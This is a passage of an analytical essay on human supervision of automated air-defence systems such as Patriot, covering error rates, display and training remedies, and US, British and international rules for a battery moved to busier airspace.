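A supervisor can also stop correct engagements by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor stops 90% of wrong engagements and 2% of correct ones. In a huge missile attack with 1,000 engagements, ten of them against friendly aircraft, the supervisor would save nine aircraft and let about 20 missiles through. At the same rates, in the 11 American engagements in Iraq in 2003, two of which were against friendly aircraft, the supervisor would have saved 1.8 aircraft and let 0.18 missiles through on average. Supervision is therefore most useful in crowded airspace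 with few attackers.

Whether a crew should fire also depends on the harm from each kind of error. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, compared with fewer than ten for shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the figures were 1,000 and ten, firing would minimise expected deaths whenever the chance of a real missile was above about 1%. But 1,000 deaths is a worst case, such as a chemical warhead hitting a crowded area. The calculation also assumes that the crew must decide at once. The slides give the flight time of Iraq's Al-Hussein missile as six to seven minutes, though a battery detects it only partway through its flight.

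A commander can avoid approving every shot by deciding beforehand which types of target the system may engage automatically. Patriot crews now do this, keeping automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This saves time when it matters most, but it still depends on the software classifying targets correctly. Both shootdowns in 2003 began when the software mislabelled an aircraft as a missile, and under the present rule that error would still allow automatic engagement.

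### Which remedies would help

Independent information is the most direct way to help a supervisor notice a wrong label. If it reduced the share of errors that the operator misses from 90% to 50%, wrong actions in the earlier example would fall from nine to five in 1,000. The best sources, such as a flight plan or another type of sensor, cannot fail for the same reasons as the system that assigned the label. In 1983, Petrov could compare a satellite warning with ground radar. Operators also need to know whether the source is working, and the new watch on *Gettysburg* did not.

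Updating the settings may achieve more than improving supervision. If better criteria cut the software's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, an operator who still missed 90% of the errors would let through 0.9 wrong actions in 1,000. This is slightly better than an excellent supervisor achieves with the old settings. But updating the settings requires knowledge of the current threat, and criteria that match it too closely may miss an unfamiliar missile.

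A better display could show the reasons for a label and the conditions it depends on. Alongside the missile symbol, the crew might read "descending towards radar, no IFF reply" and "12% of known friendly flights not answering today". From the second message, they would know that a missing reply is weak evidence of a threat. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research that people rely too heavily on a machine more often when it recommends a specific action than when it helps them analyse the situation.

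More information can also overwhelm people. CSET describes how the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, faced so many alerts that they struggled to recognise a stall. The display should therefore highlight a condition only when it is outside the range the designers expected, and show what the crew should do about it.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to make it harder for users to accept a recommendation without thinking. "Reflection machines" prompt users to reconsider their decisions, and "defeaters" give them reasons to doubt the advice. Either could help a crew that has several minutes to identify an aircraft, but if a ballistic missile is seconds away, the delay could do more harm than the mistake it prevents.

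Unscripted practice is the remedy with the clearest link to Patriot's failures. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board as wanting crews to train on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A simulator can show a trainee dozens of wrong labels in a week, whereas a real crew might not see one for years. The exercises should also include correct missile alarms that look suspicious, so that crews don't learn to distrust every alarm. But scenario writers can include only surprises they have thought of. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary, but "not a panacea".

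A supervisor who suspects a mismatch needs the authority and the means to act on it. The improvised use of standby launchers in 2003 left the tactical director one order away from an unintended launch. A safer design would let a battery commander immediately suspend automatic fire against one type of target and would show the suspension clearly on every connected display. The commander would report the decision to headquarters, which could reverse it if a mass attack began. Crews would need to practise both suspending and restoring automatic fire, since a forgotten suspension could let a missile through.

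## What do the rules on human control require when conditions change?

Imagine that an army moves an air defence battery from a remote border, where about 20 friendly and civilian flights pass each day, to a base under an air corridor that carries 800. Nobody changes the software, which mistakes one such flight in 10,000 for a missile. At the border this would happen about once every 500 days, but under the corridor it would happen about every 12 or 13 days. (The numbers are invented.)

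Most rules on autonomous weapons apply when somebody buys or modifies a weapon, and here nobody has done either.

### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes systems an operator can override, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies even with a crew watching it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected, but their software may find, identify and rank possible targets.

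The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

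The directive also requires tests in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Four of its other requirements could affect the moved battery.

| Requirement | When it applies | Effect on the moved battery |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by three senior officials | Before development and again before fielding, for new autonomous weapons and substantially different versions of approved ones | None, as long as the battery does supervised local defence |
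| Retesting | After a change to the system | None, because nobody changed it |
| Monitoring | Throughout service, for changes in the design or the operational environment | The service that owns it should find out whether it needs more tests |
| Commanders' duty | Whenever they use the weapon | They must use it consistently with its design, testing and training |

The first requirement probably does not call for a new senior review when only the battery's environment has changed. A different "intended operational environment" is among the reasons for such a review, but the rule covers modified versions of an approved weapon. A lawyer could argue that a new environment is itself a modification, though the more natural reading is that somebody must have changed the weapon.

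That argument would probably never arise, because the directive exempts many air defences from senior review. The exemption covers weapons that operators supervise while defending occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The targets must be equipment rather than people. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx all seem to qualify in their usual roles. The exemption depends on how the armed forces use a weapon, so a battery from 1985 is treated the same as one built last year.

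The exemption covers only local defence against an attack, and this limit could matter under the corridor. If commanders used automatic mode to police the airspace, for example by engaging any aircraft that strayed from its route, they would need senior approval.

Before fielding a weapon that goes through senior review, officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. They must also see evidence that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Only the more general monitoring duty in the table applies to exempt weapons. This is strange, because some of the best evidence that such changes are dangerous comes from old air defences.

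### Who would notice the change?

The monitoring duty is the only part of the directive that can clearly lead to new tests when only the environment has changed. But it sets no threshold, such as a number of flights per day, and no deadline. It also does not require anyone to restrict the weapon while they find out whether it needs more tests. The service that owns the battery has to coordinate with other offices, including the Pentagon's test office, which lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian positions in 2025.

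Some evidence suggests that monitoring gets too little attention in newer projects. In a GAO survey published in October 2026, three of ten officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The ten projects came from a list of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is. It also concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is non-binding guidance.

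The commanders' duty is more immediate. If the battery's automatic mode was tested only in nearly empty airspace, using it under the corridor would arguably be inconsistent with that testing. But a commander needs to know what the tests covered to recognise this, and before 2003 the Army's training left out test findings about Patriot's misclassified tracks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticises the directive as too weak, cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the review. A Pentagon official who was asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon may have held reviews in secret, or nearly every weapon may have qualified for an exemption.

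### An update due in September 2026

The directive itself has rarely had major updates. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 version was the first since 2012.

President Donald Trump ordered another revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. On 16 September, Defense News still described the 2023 version as the rule in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

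An annual review should stop the directive from going another decade without revision. But officials would review the policy, not each battery's surroundings. The memorandum's stated reason for the review is that AI is changing quickly, which doesn't cover changes unrelated to AI, such as a busier air corridor.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill contains detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. It is uncertain whether the Senate rules will win final passage.

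The American armed forces expect people to do more supervising. Unpublished targeting guidance from April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Since the 1980s, Patriot crews using automatic mode have worked roughly as the guidance envisions, so their record is relevant to the new systems too.

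### When is an old weapon new?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous weapon.

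The meaning of "method" largely determines whether a state must review an old weapon again when it uses the weapon differently. On a broad reading, a method of warfare is a way of using a weapon, so a new use needs a review. Supporters of this reading can add that a review considers the circumstances of use, so if the lawyers who approved the battery assumed almost empty airspace, their conclusion does not cover a corridor full of airliners.

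On a narrow reading of Article 36, moving the battery does not require a new legal review, because the battery is doing the same thing in a different place. The article applies to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and these steps normally happen before a weapon reaches the troops. If every change of location counted as a new method, lawyers would have to review thousands of routine moves.

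In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to repeat a review if a modification changed how a weapon functions. It also accepted that a weapon's lawfulness depends partly on how armed forces expect to use it. The first point does not cover an unmodified battery that is moved, but the second supports reviewing it again. Requiring another review makes more sense when the move invalidates something the first review relied on. It would be excessive for a move from one empty border to another.

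Even then, the lawyers would examine the risk to airliners but not to friendly fighters, because the law of war protects civilians but does not prohibit shooting down friendly aircraft by mistake. Directive 3000.09 covers both risks, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes force against anyone the commanders or operators did not mean to target.

Article 57 of the same treaty applies whether or not the weapon is new. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This would bind the battery's crew from their first day under the corridor. However, a crew with seconds to decide may be able to verify very little, so the useful checks have to happen before the move.

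### British policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is more useful for the moved battery than the American wording because the involvement required depends on context. An operator who only monitors automatic mode might be enough at the border but not under the corridor. However, the policy does not specify how much traffic would require more human involvement, and it may not cover an old battery whose software uses fixed rules rather than AI.

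Britain's practice of requiring safety cases could have more effect, because each one applies to a particular environment, and the environment has changed. If the battery's safety case relied on there being few civilian flights, its owners would have to revise the argument or find new evidence, even though the weapon is the same. This depends on whether the traffic assumption was written down in the original safety case.

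### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude by the end of that year. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement".

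Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin formal negotiations on a binding instrument failed to win consensus. The month before, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The CCW has fewer parties than that, and the General Assembly can decide by vote, so supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one there. But a treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them.

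For now, the talks impose no duty on the army that moves the battery. Any future duty will depend on whether the experts include weapons already in service. The American directive regulates long-serving air defences more lightly than other autonomous weapons if they are used for supervised local defence.

Drafts that the experts discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Limits on the area could make moving the weapon legally important, but only if the definition of the area included what flies there as well as its boundaries.

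The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A battery that aims at aircraft and missiles would probably be restricted rather than banned. But "unpredictable" could also describe how a weapon behaves in a particular place. Engineers might predict the battery's behaviour well at the border, where they have years of recordings, but poorly under the corridor, where they have none. If the ban applied to each use of a weapon, moving the battery could make its automatic mode unlawful until somebody had tested it there.

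### Approval that ends when conditions change

An approval could instead list the conditions it covers and stop applying outside them. In civil aviation, for example, an aircraft without approved ice protection may not fly into known icing, even if nobody has altered it since its last inspection.

A certificate for the battery might allow it to engage aircraft automatically only when there are fewer than 50 friendly and civilian flights a day and at least 95% of them answer IFF. Under the corridor, that permission would end on the first day, and nobody would have to decide whether the battery was "new" or "modified". Permission to engage ballistic missiles could have its own conditions. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, similarly argued that policymakers should consider not only how autonomous a system is but also how it fails in a particular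 environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

If the certificate also limited the speed or number of attacking missiles, an enemy could exceed those limits, and the battery would lose its permission to fire when people most needed protection. The conditions should therefore cover things the owner can measure in advance, such as civilian traffic, running time and data links. The certifying office would also have to resist pressure to set limits so wide that no deployment could exceed them.

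### The cost of waiting for a review

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has moved American policy on counter-drone systems towards fewer repeated reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders in a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept slow bureaucracy when the threat is moving fast.

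The concern is reasonable. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba had asked for a counter-drone system before the attack that killed six of them, although nobody has shown that a safety review caused the refusal.

Under the memorandum, the armed services may not review a system's safety a second time if it has the same configuration and purpose as before, except where "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If the moved battery were a counter-drone system, the corridor's traffic could count as such a change. But somebody would first have to notice the traffic and argue that it was material, and an official who refuses a request must justify the refusal in writing. (The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026),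 in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so details may have changed.)

The case against long reviews is strongest for urgent software updates. Suppose that two ballistic missiles a week are aimed at a city, and an update would raise the share its battery stops from 20% to 60%. Waiting 30 days for a review would let through about 3.4 more missiles than releasing the update at once. A two-day check would let through only about 0.2 more, and would often be justified because a hurried update can introduce a new fault, as Skeel believes happened to Patriot's clock.

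A battery that has been moved can start work before the review is finished. The memorandum already allows conditional and time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems when tests indicate a manageable risk. An army could approve the moved battery on the condition that operators authorise every shot at an aircraft. It could also record how the software labels air traffic. At 800 flights a day, it would take about 38 days to record the 30,000 flights needed to reliably find an error that occurs once in 10,000 flights.

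This condition would not protect an aircraft that the software had mislabelled as a missile, as happened in 2003. Until the recordings show how often the software makes that mistake under the corridor, the commander may want to require operators to authorise shots at targets labelled as missiles too, unless a missile attack has already begun.
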